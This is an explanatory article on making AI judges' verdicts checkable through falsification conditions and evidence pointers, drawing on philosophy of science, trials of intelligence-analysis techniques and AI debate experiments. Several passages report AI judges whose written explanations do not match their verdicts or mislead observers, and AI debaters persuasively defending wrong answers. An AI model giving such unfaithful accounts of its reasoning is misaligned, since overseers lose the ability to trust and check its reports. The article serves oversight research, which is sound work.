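# Requiring AI critics to state falsification conditions for their verdicts

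## What is a falsification condition, and what is it meant to add to a verdict?

Developers increasingly use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to check the work of other AI systems. An AI judge decides whether a piece of work is right, or which of two pieces is better. A critic reports faults in a piece of work for a judge or a person to act on. Either one's conclusion is called a verdict, such as "correct", "unsupported" or "A is better". Developers use verdicts to rank models, choose the best of several answers and train new models, which takes so many verdicts that people can recheck only a small share of them.

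One proposal for making AI critics' verdicts easier to trust is to require each verdict to include a falsification condition and an evidence pointer. The falsification condition states what evidence would reverse the verdict. The evidence pointer gives the exact place the verdict is based on, such as a quotation, a line of code or a table cell. A verdict with both is called a structured critique. No controlled trial of the whole format seems to exist, so the case for or against it has to come from tests of its parts and from older thinking about what makes a claim testable.

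### Why a verdict is hard to check

Under a typical prompt, such as the one reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025), an AI judge compares two answers to a user's question, gives a short explanation, and then prints A, B or C (for a tie) in square brackets. A reader who sees only the letter has to read both answers and judge them afresh to check it, which is the work the AI judge was meant to save.

A critic's explanation may have little to do with its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) had five small open models compare pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, a single model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, and only the labels varied, attributing one summary to a language model and the other to older extractive software. Even when the labels did not change the verdict, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned toward the label,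 as did 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's and 10% or fewer of each of the other three models'. All five models are old, the only task was summarisation, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

Newer models show a related problem. In one test in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict, with the option of taking neither side. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side in 27 verdicts, and in 18 of them it had itself listed opposing evidence. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33. Some of this evidence may have been weak, since anything the judge listed as opposing was counted. Still, a judge can evidently write down evidence that ought to change its verdict and then give the verdict anyway, so requiring it to write down falsification conditions as well may not change its verdicts.

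*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own choices help an observer, on average, predict how those models behave. About 7% of the explanations from frontier models misled every predictor in the experiment, compared with about 15% for two very small models. But an auditor can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is one of the misleading ones.

Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, propose basing trust in AI results on evidence that a sceptic can check without trusting the model, rather than on explanations. Their simplest example is whether 474,397,531 is prime. A model that answers "yes" can also supply a Pratt certificate, a short set of numbers that proves primality through a few steps of modular arithmetic, which the sceptic can check with a calculator. The certificate is much easier to check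 than to find. Most of what AI judges assess, such as summaries, essays and claims in research reports, has no such certificate. The structured critique is meant to provide some of the same benefit where proof isn't possible.

### The three parts on one example

Suppose that a report on a medical trial contains the sentence "the trial cut deaths by 20%". An AI judge with the trial's results in front of it returns the following:

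- Verdict: unsupported.
- Evidence pointer: the results table, which reports only hospital admissions.
- Falsification condition: a mortality comparison with a control group would reverse the verdict.

A person can open the table and see within seconds whether it reports deaths. But a verdict of "unsupported" applies to the whole source, and the deaths may be reported in an appendix, so checking one table cannot confirm the verdict. The falsification condition gives the auditor something specific to search for in the rest of the document and makes clear that finding it would count against the verdict.

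The condition is also a little loose as written. A mortality comparison showing a 3% reduction would meet it, even though that result would contradict the sentence about 20%. A tighter version would require deaths in the treated and control groups of this trial, with about a fifth fewer among the treated. This would add one line and leave much less to argue about afterwards.

People sometimes write falsification conditions for their own claims. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), a report on what the logs of AI agents can establish in law, ends with a register of 33 claims and lists what would falsify the most exposed ones. For example, the claim that no current governance framework, by itself, produces records adequate for certain legal findings would be falsified by a single framework in current use that does. The report also notes that a log can be provably unaltered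 and still not record the relevant fact. Similarly, an evidence pointer can lead to a real table, quoted exactly, that has no bearing on the verdict.

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, September 2026) describes a working AI system that comes close to the format. Before seeing any candidate answer, a model draws up criteria for the task, each with a list of "concrete falsifiers". The judging model must then cite numbered pieces of evidence for each verdict, and the software replaces any verdict that lacks a valid citation with "unknown". However, the falsifiers describe what would show that an answer fails the criterion, not what would show that the judge's verdict is mistaken. The experiments also did not isolate the effect of the falsifiers. The full system, which also repairs candidate answers, beat a ranking-only method in nine of 16 comparisons, tied in four and lost in three,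 but those results cannot show what the falsifiers or the citations contributed.

### Wrong verdict or changed mind?

The falsification condition "A mortality comparison with a control group would reverse this verdict" can mean two things, and the difference matters for every test of requiring critics to state such conditions.

A falsification condition can be a statement about evidence. If a critic calls a claimed reduction "unsupported", the condition might be that a trial comparison exists and shows the reduction. If one does, the verdict is wrong, whoever gave it. Anyone who understands trials can assess that condition without consulting the critic.

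It can also be a forecast that this particular judge will change its verdict if shown the comparison. Knowledge of trials does not help to check this forecast. That requires a re-run test, which means adding the mortality table to the source, asking the judge again in a fresh context, and seeing whether the verdict reverses.

A judge can correctly state what evidence should change its verdict but wrongly forecast what would change it. It may name the right evidence and then keep its verdict of "unsupported" when that evidence arrives, or it may also be ready to switch for a much worse reason, such as a confident sentence in the abstract. An auditor who wants to know whether the report is accurate needs the statement about evidence to be correct, while someone who wants to know what the judge's verdicts depend on needs the forecast to be correct.

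*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) evaluates models' explanations of denied requests as forecasts, by whether acting on the explanation would in fact change the decision. The paper also touches on a complication in writing falsification conditions. When several reasons would each be enough to produce a decision, removing only one changes nothing. Suppose the trial neither reported deaths nor had a control group. The verdict would still be "unsupported" if the trial added only the deaths, or only a control group with data on admissions. The condition in the example avoids this problem because it requires both.

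On either reading, a falsification condition differs from a witness, which is an object that proves a fault now and that anyone can check without judging the whole work. For example, the factorization 7 × 13 is a witness against a model's claim that 91 is prime, and an input on which a program fails is a witness against the program. A falsification condition instead describes something that would count against the critic and may never turn up. *Maestro* (2026), a system for writing formal proofs, includes a "falsification judge" that requires a witness: it accepts a claimed refutation only if a computer has compiled a proof of the exact negation, or a faithful countermodel. A verdict of "unsupported" usually has no witness in this sense, because nobody can show an absence of support directly.

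### Popper, and the reply to Popper

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), Popper recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had never seen the child, but he immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. Because every case fitted the theory, none of them tested it. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, could have failed a test. It predicted a shift in the apparent position of stars near the sun, which the eclipse observations of 1919 might not have shown. Popper concluded that confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions,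 and that it is a flaw in a theory if no conceivable event could refute it.

An AI critic can make complaints that apply to any work, such as "the argument needs more support" or "the code could handle edge cases better". If it must also state what would show the complaint to be mistaken, it has to specify which support is missing or which edge case the code handles badly.

The chapter *Falsifiability* in Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* defines a theory as falsifiable if it rules out at least one conceivable statement of particular fact. Popper calls the statements it rules out its potential falsifiers. A theory is falsified only when scientists accept statements that contradict it, and Popper wanted a reproducible effect behind those statements, not a few stray observations. A falsification condition names a potential falsifier of a verdict, and the verdict is falsified only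 when somebody finds what the condition describes and accepts it. Popper was writing about general theories, not verdicts on single sentences of a report, so the proposal borrows the form of his criterion more than its purpose. Requiring only one potential falsifier is also a weak requirement, because a critic could satisfy it with a condition that nobody expects to be met. Popper's answer was that testability comes in degrees, and that a theory is better the more it rules out.

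The standard objection is older than Popper's book. The physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. Newton's theory of light as a stream of projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault measured it and found the opposite. Duhem says this result refuted the assumptions behind the prediction as a group, without showing which of them was false. Physicists might have kept the projectile theory by changing another assumption. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to locate an ailment from its effects on the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that any statement can be "held true come what may" if we make large enough adjustments elsewhere.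 Philosophers call the combined view the Duhem-Quine thesis.

Much the same problem arises with AI judges. When the mortality table turns up, the judge may keep its verdict, arguing that the control group was poorly matched, that the table comes from a later phase of the trial, or that it counts deaths in an odd way. Any of these might be a good reason. According to Ivanova, Duhem thought that no rule could tell scientists when to give up the theory and when to blame an assumption, and that they ultimately rely on intuition, though later philosophers have proposed strategies for locating the error.

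Popper granted that logic alone cannot stop people from explaining away evidence against a theory. His remedy was to decide beforehand not to do this, and to accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it does not make the theoretical system less testable. To methodologists who study AI judges, this remedy seems the useful part to borrow.

A falsification condition is most useful when the critic commits to it before the evidence arrives. The more it specifies in advance (which trial, which control group, how large a reduction), the less room the critic has to explain away a result that contradicts the verdict.

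Quine's essay also suggests that the format should fit best when a verdict is closely tied to particular experiences. He allowed that some statements have much closer ties of this kind than others, and his example was a statement about brick houses on Elm Street. "This table reports no deaths" is similarly close to experience. A critic defending it has far less room to adjust its other claims than one defending "This essay's argument is weak."

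### The rebuttal slot in Toulmin's model

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin developed a similar idea by studying everyday and legal argument. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains the six elements of his scheme using its best-known example, the question of whether a man called Harry is a British subject. The verdict on the trial can be broken down into the same elements.

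| Element | Harry | The verdict on the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The sentence about deaths is unsupported |
| Datum | Harry's birthplace is Bermuda | The results table reports only hospital admissions |
| Warrant | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | A claim about deaths needs figures on deaths |
| Backing | The nationality statutes | Normal practice in reporting trials |
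| Qualifier | Presumably | The judge's confidence, say 90% |
| Rebuttal | His parents were aliens, or he has become an American | A mortality comparison with a control group exists |

A structured critique therefore has a claim, a datum and a rebuttal, but no place for the warrant. In the trial example, the warrant is too obvious to need stating. In other cases, the warrant itself is mistaken. For example, a judge that wrongly accepts only randomised trials as support for a medical claim could give an accurate pointer and a clear falsification condition, and still reach the wrong verdict.

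Bex and Prakken, in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, point out that Toulmin uses "rebuttal" ambiguously. Sometimes he means a circumstance that withdraws the support for a claim, and sometimes one that establishes the opposite. They settle on withdrawal. The same distinction applies to verdicts. If the judge misread the table, it loses its ground for "unsupported", but the sentence about deaths is no better supported than before. The mortality comparison shows that the sentence has support after all. A falsification condition is supposed to state what would reverse the verdict, so it should name evidence that establishes the opposite, as the mortality comparison does.

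### The arithmetic

Probability can measure how strong evidence must be to reverse a verdict. If a judge is 90% confident in the verdict "unsupported", the odds in favour of that verdict are 9 to 1. New evidence divides those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the verdict is wrong than if it is right. To bring the verdict below even odds, the ratio must exceed 9, or 99 if the judge is 99% confident. An auditor can use this to check a judge's consistency. If a judge reports 99% confidence but names reversing evidence with a ratio of only 10, the two are inconsistent, because that evidence would still leave confidence in the verdict at about 91%.

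The less obvious result concerns evidence that fails to turn up. Say there is a 10% chance that a search of the appendices will find something that would cut the judge's confidence to 30%. Confidence before the search must equal the average of the possible confidences after it, weighted by their chances, because a judge that expected to end up lower on average should already have moved. Writing *c* for the confidence after a search that finds nothing:

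0.90 = (0.10 × 0.30) + (0.90 × *c*)

This gives *c* = 0.87 / 0.90, or about 97%. Finding nothing in the search therefore has to raise confidence by almost seven points. Toulmin described the same effect without numbers. In his example, learning that Harry's parents were not aliens tends to confirm that he is British, because it rules out one way the claim could be wrong.

The same equation shows that if no finding could lower a judge's confidence in a verdict, no finding could support the verdict either. If the judge is 90% confident and no possible finding would take it below 90%, then none can take it above 90%, because the average must still be 90%.

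An empty search raises confidence more when it was more likely to succeed. If the chance of finding the reversing evidence is 1% instead of 10%, confidence rises only to 90.6%. This puts Popper's demand for risk into numbers, and it applies to both far-fetched conditions and lazy searches. Writing the condition down does not raise confidence unless somebody also looks for the evidence. The numbers also assume that "90%" is a sound probability, which a model's stated confidence may not be. Tomihari and Ichikawa warn that the ratio their verifier outputs is not an observed likelihood ratio, and they treat their own odds formula as a rule of thumb for combining scores.

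### Three separate hopes

Supporters of falsification conditions can hope for three benefits. Verdicts might improve because a critic that has to say what evidence would reverse its verdict may look for that evidence before deciding. False alarms (reported faults that are not there) might fall because a vague complaint is harder to fit into the format than a specific one. Audits might take less time because a person can search for the one thing the condition names instead of rereading everything.

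Success on one count does not guarantee success on the others. A critic could raise fewer false alarms by reporting less, and miss real faults that are hard to put in the required form. An audit could become quicker but worse if the reader checks only the place the critic points to; *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites earlier work in which readers relied too much on wrong explanations. Good evidence can also fail to improve the judge's accuracy. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested whether a model could tell when a formal mathematical statement departs from its informal original. Adding computer-checked evidence to the judge's prompt left accuracy essentially unchanged (0.840 with the evidence, 0.845 without), because the judge already flagged most of what the evidence showed. Judged by accuracy alone, that evidence would seem useless, but a person checking the judge's work might still have found it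 the quickest place to start.

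## Have similar requirements improved human judgment?

Intelligence agencies want analysts to reach sound conclusions that other people can check, which is much the same as what developers want from AI critics. They therefore teach structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures that make analysts set out hypotheses, evidence and assumptions before they conclude. Psychologists have tested one of these techniques several times. The trials tested whole procedures rather than falsification conditions alone, but in one of them researchers recorded what analysts wrote when a procedure asked for something similar.

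### The US intelligence standard

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for their written analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The rules were partly a response to the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University, was one of several estimates that stated confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress ordered regular evaluations of how analysts reach and express their judgments, and the 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain its basis.

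ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the version that replaced it, covers most of what a structured critique contains. Analysts should describe the quality and credibility of the sources behind a judgment and identify indicators that, "if detected, would alter judgments". Under a companion directive on citations, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, they should also describe the source features relevant to a specific judgment, which is roughly what an evidence pointer does.

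This is nearly a falsification condition, but it is weaker in two ways. The directive calls for such indicators only "as appropriate", so an analyst can leave them out. And evidence can alter a judgment without reversing it, for example by moving it from "very likely" (80% to 95% on the directive's scale) to "likely" (55% to 80%).

ICD 203 goes further than the structured critique in another respect. Under the directive, analysts should state any assumption essential to an argument and explain how the judgment would be affected if the assumption were wrong. This gives them a place to state a warrant, the element of Toulmin's scheme that the structured critique lacks. Richards Heuer, the CIA analyst who developed several of these techniques, similarly advises analysts in *Improving Intelligence Analysis* to ask whether different assumptions would lead to different conclusions.

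No public trial seems to have compared analysts who follow ICD 203 with analysts who don't. ODNI has reviewers grade reports against the standards, but *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the grading method is reliable and valid. It also notes that the document describing the method does not appear to be public. Accuracy is one of the nine standards, but a reviewer who reads a forecast soon after publication can't know whether it will come true, so good grades are mostly evidence that a report contains the required parts.

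### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, step by step

Much better evidence exists on Heuer's best-known technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give its eight steps:

1. Identify all the possible hypotheses.
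2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings only, and rank the hypothesis with the least inconsistency as the most likely.
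6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Identify indicators to watch for in future.

Step 8 resembles the falsification condition. ACH conflicts with probability theory at step 5, as a small example shows.

Suppose an auditor has only some of the documents from a medical trial and wants to know whether the trial recorded any deaths (hypothesis A) or none (hypothesis B). The auditor knows four facts. The table gives an invented probability of each fact under each hypothesis, with the ACH rating in brackets.

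| Evidence | If A is true | If B is true | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results table reports hospital admissions | 0.9 (+2) | 0.9 (+2) | 1 |
| The patients were seriously ill | 0.9 (+2) | 0.3 (0) | 3 |
| The trial followed patients for five years | 0.9 (+2) | 0.3 (0) | 3 |
| The trial had a small budget | 0.1 (−1) | 0.3 (0) | 1/3 |

Step 4 removes the first row, which is equally probable either way. Step 5 then scores A at −1 and B at 0, so the auditor concludes that the trial probably did not record deaths.

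Bayes' theorem gives the opposite answer. If the facts are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply to 1 × 3 × 3 × 1/3 = 3. Starting from even odds, that makes A 75% likely. The severity of the illness and the length of the study both favour A because they are much more probable under A, though neither is very surprising under B. The ACH score ignores that kind of support.

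The ranking depends on where the auditor draws the line between "neutral" and "inconsistent", which the method does not specify. An experienced user might argue that 0.3 deserves a rating of −1 and 0.1 a rating of −2, which would rank the hypotheses correctly, with A at −2 and B at −3. Mandel and colleagues describe three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against one hypothesis, for a total of −5, and that three items count more strongly against another. The second total could be −6, −5 or −3, depending on how readily each analyst gives a −2. The three analysts would then rank the hypotheses in three different ways while agreeing about all the evidence.

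The matrix also doesn't include how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence. If one such trial in ten records deaths, the evidence in the table raises the probability of A from 10% to only 25%, but the ACH scores would be the same at any base rate.

ACH can still get the ranking right. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, work through a case about whether a graffiti suspect is a gang member or a street artist. ACH and Bayes' theorem both rank the gang-member hypothesis higher, but only Bayes' theorem gives a probability (84%).

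Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule of counting only inconsistencies comes from a misreading of Popper, who meant his criterion for general theories. Few single observations could refute a claim about a particular country's weapons programme. Falsification conditions for verdicts have the same problem, because most of the evidence a critic could name will change how likely the verdict is to be correct without proving or refuting it.

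### What happened when analysts used it

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami recruited 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience, and randomly assigned half of them to learn and use ACH. The other half could work however they liked and received the training after the experiment. All the analysts then judged which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. From this information, Bayes' theorem gives the correct probabilities: 46% for the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

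In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined what the same 50 people had written while working. The table combines results from both papers. A p-value below 0.05 is usually taken to mean that chance alone is an unlikely explanation for a difference.

| Measure | ACH group | Control group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points | 0.14 |
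| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% | 0.13 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 | <0.001 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 0.002 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 | 0.85 |
| Final conclusion matched own earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 | 0.007 |

The ACH group did slightly worse on accuracy and coherence (whether the probabilities fit together), but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but only weak evidence of harm. Random numbers would have given an average error of 33 points, so neither group did well, and Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that this made it harder to detect a difference between the groups.

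ACH did make analysts much better at telling which evidence was useful. Among ACH users, however, that skill had almost no relation to accuracy, whereas control analysts who judged usefulness well also tended to give better probabilities. One possible reason is that only three ACH users took population shares into account. On the 12 characteristics alone, the captive fits Acanda slightly better than Conda, but Conda is the right answer because it has 30% of the population and Acanda has 5%.

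Only five of the 25 people in the ACH group relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as step 5 of the method requires, while 19 counted evidence both for and against. The 19 were probably right not to follow step 5, given how it affects the arithmetic.

The most relevant figures for falsification conditions come from step 8. Of the 25 ACH users, 18 supplied at least one indicator, for a total of 68. Dhami and colleagues coded 22 indicators as confirming the analyst's conclusion, 19 as counting against it, and 27 as able to do either depending on the circumstances. So only 28% of the indicators would clearly count against the analyst's conclusion, even though the analysts were recently trained professionals with the step written out in front of them. The instruction did not require disconfirming indicators, and a stricter one might have produced more. The study also did not test whether analysts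 with better indicators reached better conclusions.

Defenders of ACH can fairly object that real intelligence never comes with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore ran a trial with vaguer evidence, in which 227 Canadian graduates judged six graffiti cases. Each case had a background check that called one hypothesis "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with official grades such as "fairly reliable". Participants first said what probability they attached to each phrase, so the researchers could apply Bayes' theorem to each person's own numbers. The trial measured coherence rather than accuracy, because the cases had no independently correct answers.

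ACH brought no improvement on any measure. In both groups, people's probabilities favoured the hypothesis implied by their own numbers only about 65% of the time. Their probabilities were also far too cautious, averaging 13 points from 50/50 when their own numbers implied 33. ACH users were slightly less consistent between mirror-image cases (a gap of 22 points against 18, p = 0.051). Even a report that a participant considered no better than a coin flip moved the ACH ratings towards the hypothesis it mentioned, about a third as much as a certain report did.

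Other trials of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) had similar results. Karvetski and Mandel report that Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias (favouring evidence for a preferred hypothesis) nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. They also describe a 2020 experiment they ran with Irwin, in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated facts as independent evidence, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see. Maegherman and colleagues tested ACH on 191 law students in 2020. Students in both the ACH and comparison groups preferred questions that might clear a suspect to questions that might incriminate one, and only about a third of the ACH group said they had used its matrix.

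The favourable evidence is older and more limited. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) cites a 2000 paper by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, who found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches. In a 2008 experiment with only 24 participants, Lehner and colleagues found less confirmation bias among ACH users without analytic experience, but not among experienced ones.

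Analysts may also not have the fault ACH is supposed to correct. In a more recent study, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets judged ready-made matrices. Their choices showed that 66% weighed evidence on both sides, about 19% relied only on consistent evidence, and about 15% relied only on inconsistent evidence, as ACH prescribes. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with a third of those who relied on inconsistencies alone. In a companion experiment with 161 students and staff at a UK university, people relied less on confirming evidence when the hypotheses were in rows than when they were in columns, where ACH puts them.

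### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues had more success with two statistical corrections that ask nothing extra of the analyst.

One correction is to recalibrate each analyst's probabilities by replacing them with the nearest set that adds up to 100%. For example, probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% for the four tribes would become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15, a reduction of 35%, and removed nearly all of the difference between the ACH and control groups. The other correction is to average the recalibrated answers of several analysts. Averaging all 50 reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original figure, and averaging groups of only three gave most of the benefit.

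These gains look a little less impressive beside a simple benchmark. Someone who ignored the evidence and answered 25% for every tribe would have had an average error of about 14 points, slightly less than the typical analyst's error after recalibration. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging random numbers reduced error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers. But averaging the analysts' answers also brought the order of the four tribes closer to the correct one, which averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts' answers did contain some information.

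The task had one set of correct probabilities, so we can't tell from it how well the corrections work in general. But Mandel and colleagues also cite a classified US prediction market where analysts' pooled forecasts were substantially more accurate than conventional forecasts on the same questions.

### Listing reasons against one's own answer

ACH is a long procedure. Some shorter exercises from psychology are more like writing a one-sentence falsification condition, and they have had better results than ACH.

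In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and had them state their confidence. People in such experiments are usually overconfident. In one version, participants chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only those who wrote just a reason against their answer stated confidence that better matched how often they were right. The improvement was in their confidence ratings, which can become more accurate without any change in the answers.

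In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a different instruction on people with strong views about the death penalty who were reading research on whether it deters murder. They told some readers to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had found the opposite. According to Dhami and colleagues, this made people less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence. Telling people to be fair and unbiased had much less effect. Dhami and colleagues also cite work by Williams and Mandel in which people gave more accurate and coherent probabilities when the question spelled out the alternative, asking for the chance of something happening "rather than not".

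Asking for more alternatives can backfire, however. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker had people read about a historical war, learn how it ended, and list either two or ten ways it might have ended differently. Those who had to list ten saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than did those who listed two. According to the researchers, people found it hard to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were weak. The experiment concerned hindsight, not verdicts on somebody else's work, and it would be worth replicating before anyone used it to limit the number of conditions.

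The exercises that worked required people to produce a specific thought that went against their own view. Step 8 of ACH did not, which may be why most of the indicators it produced were confirming or neutral. A falsification condition is closer to those exercises, since by definition it has to count against the verdict. The timing differs, though. Koriat and colleagues' participants wrote their reasons before stating their confidence, whereas a critic that writes its condition after a final verdict can no longer use it to adjust that verdict.

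### The defence from transparency

Besides promising accuracy, Heuer recommended ACH particularly for controversial issues, where analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgment. On this view, a technique could be worth using even if it left accuracy unchanged, because a supervisor could see where the reasoning went wrong.

The evidence from the 50 UK analysts is mixed. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix, so a supervisor who checked only the matrix would have reviewed reasoning that did not produce the conclusion. Only one of the 25 applied the rating scale consistently across all the evidence, compared with four of the nine control analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. Dhami and colleagues conclude that ACH may make analysis harder to audit, since inconsistent work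 makes the source of an error hard to find.

But the same figures can also support the defenders. The researchers could compare written reasoning with conclusions for all 25 ACH users but only 16 of the 25 control analysts, because the other nine hadn't written down enough. Those nine may have been just as inconsistent. A mismatch between a matrix and a conclusion is also useful to a supervisor who checks for it.

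Dhami and colleagues describe a study by Murukannaiah and others in which 20 students used either ACH or a version that added questions about each argument's premises. The students given the added questions stated their assumptions more explicitly, and their reasoning was more repeatable, but it is unclear whether the questions would improve accuracy.

A simple experiment would settle whether the matrix helps reviewers. It would give them finished analyses containing planted errors, some with the matrix and some without, and measure how many errors they find and how long they take. None of these trials did that. Agencies have adopted the techniques partly to aid review, but researchers have measured their effect on reviewers less than their other effects.

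### From analysts to AI judges

Some of ACH's problems are arithmetic and would affect an AI judge just as much. A score that counts only the evidence against each answer discards information. A matrix without base rates will mislead a model, as it misled the analysts, unless the model adds them itself. A developer who scores verdicts by the number of citations would repeat the mistake that ACH users made with correlated facts, because two citations of the same underlying fact are not two pieces of evidence.

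Recalibration carries over to AI critics for the same reason. If a judge puts "supported" at 60% and "unsupported" at 70%, software can rescale the numbers to total 100% without understanding the case. Averaging is less certain to help, because it works when judges make different mistakes, and three runs of one model may share a blind spot that three analysts do not.

AI judges also seem to show a gap between written working and final conclusion. Those in *Cherry-pick Override* that took a side despite their own opposing evidence resemble the nine analysts whose conclusions did not match their matrices. The causes may differ, but in both cases the precaution is to compare the conclusion with the working instead of assuming it follows.

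Other findings depend more on human psychology. Listing ten alternatives caused trouble because the task felt hard, and there is little reason to assume that a language model treats effort as evidence in that way. A model asked for ten falsification conditions could still produce eight poor ones, which would waste an auditor's time. Analysts also skipped steps they disliked, whereas software can reject an AI critic's output until every field is filled. A neutral indicator would pass that check, so the instruction needs to require evidence that would reverse the verdict, and somebody has to test whether it would.

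Heuer's techniques are also based on the view that analysts fail because of biases in human thinking. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, criticises Heuer and his collaborator Randolph Pherson for neglecting plain errors of logic. The objection is stronger for AI judges, whose typical errors may differ from those of humans. Developers should find out what errors a judge makes before choosing an exercise to correct them, a step the agencies largely skipped with ACH.

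Karvetski and Mandel suggest that following a procedure may also distract analysts from the problem itself. They expect this to hurt the best analysts most, because those analysts reason best unaided. They did not test the idea, but researchers can test it in AI judges by comparing strong and weak models on the same task, with and without a required output format.

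## Does pointing to exact evidence help a judge who cannot read everything?

People who act on an AI critic's verdict often have not read the document being judged. An evidence pointer lets them check the verdict against one short passage, but this works only if the passage contains enough information. Researchers have tested this by showing a judge only the parts of a text that other people or models choose to quote. None of these experiments required falsification conditions, so their results apply only to the evidence pointer.

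### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Most of the experiments use debate, in which two debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took hard questions about science-fiction stories and gave the judge two possible answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. The debaters had read the story, which averaged about 27,700 characters. The judge, always a human in this experiment, had not. A debate went as follows:

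1. The judge gives a probability for each answer before hearing any arguments.
2. Each debater writes an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. The debaters then take turns. A turn can contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlights quoted text so the judge knows it is verbatim.
4. After each round the judge updates the probabilities, can ask questions, and either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty to continue.

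At these limits, the two debaters could together reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argues unopposed for one answer. Half the time, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer. Consultants had twice the space of a single debater, so the judge could see as much quoted text per round as in a debate.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories from the same collection, but AI models wrote all the arguments. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly and unverified if it did not, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Another model picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds, with at most 900 words in total.

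The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Who argued, and who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, human judges (2023) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, human judges (2023) | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, human judges (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, AI judge (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 2023 advantage for human debate rests on 154 debates and 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, the researchers found no significant difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 made poor use of the story. In debates, it supplied 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and 35% of its quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. It was also less convincing than humans when defending wrong answers in consultancies. Judges were right 87% of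 the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human did. Within months, better prompting and a stronger model gave AI debate a clear advantage.

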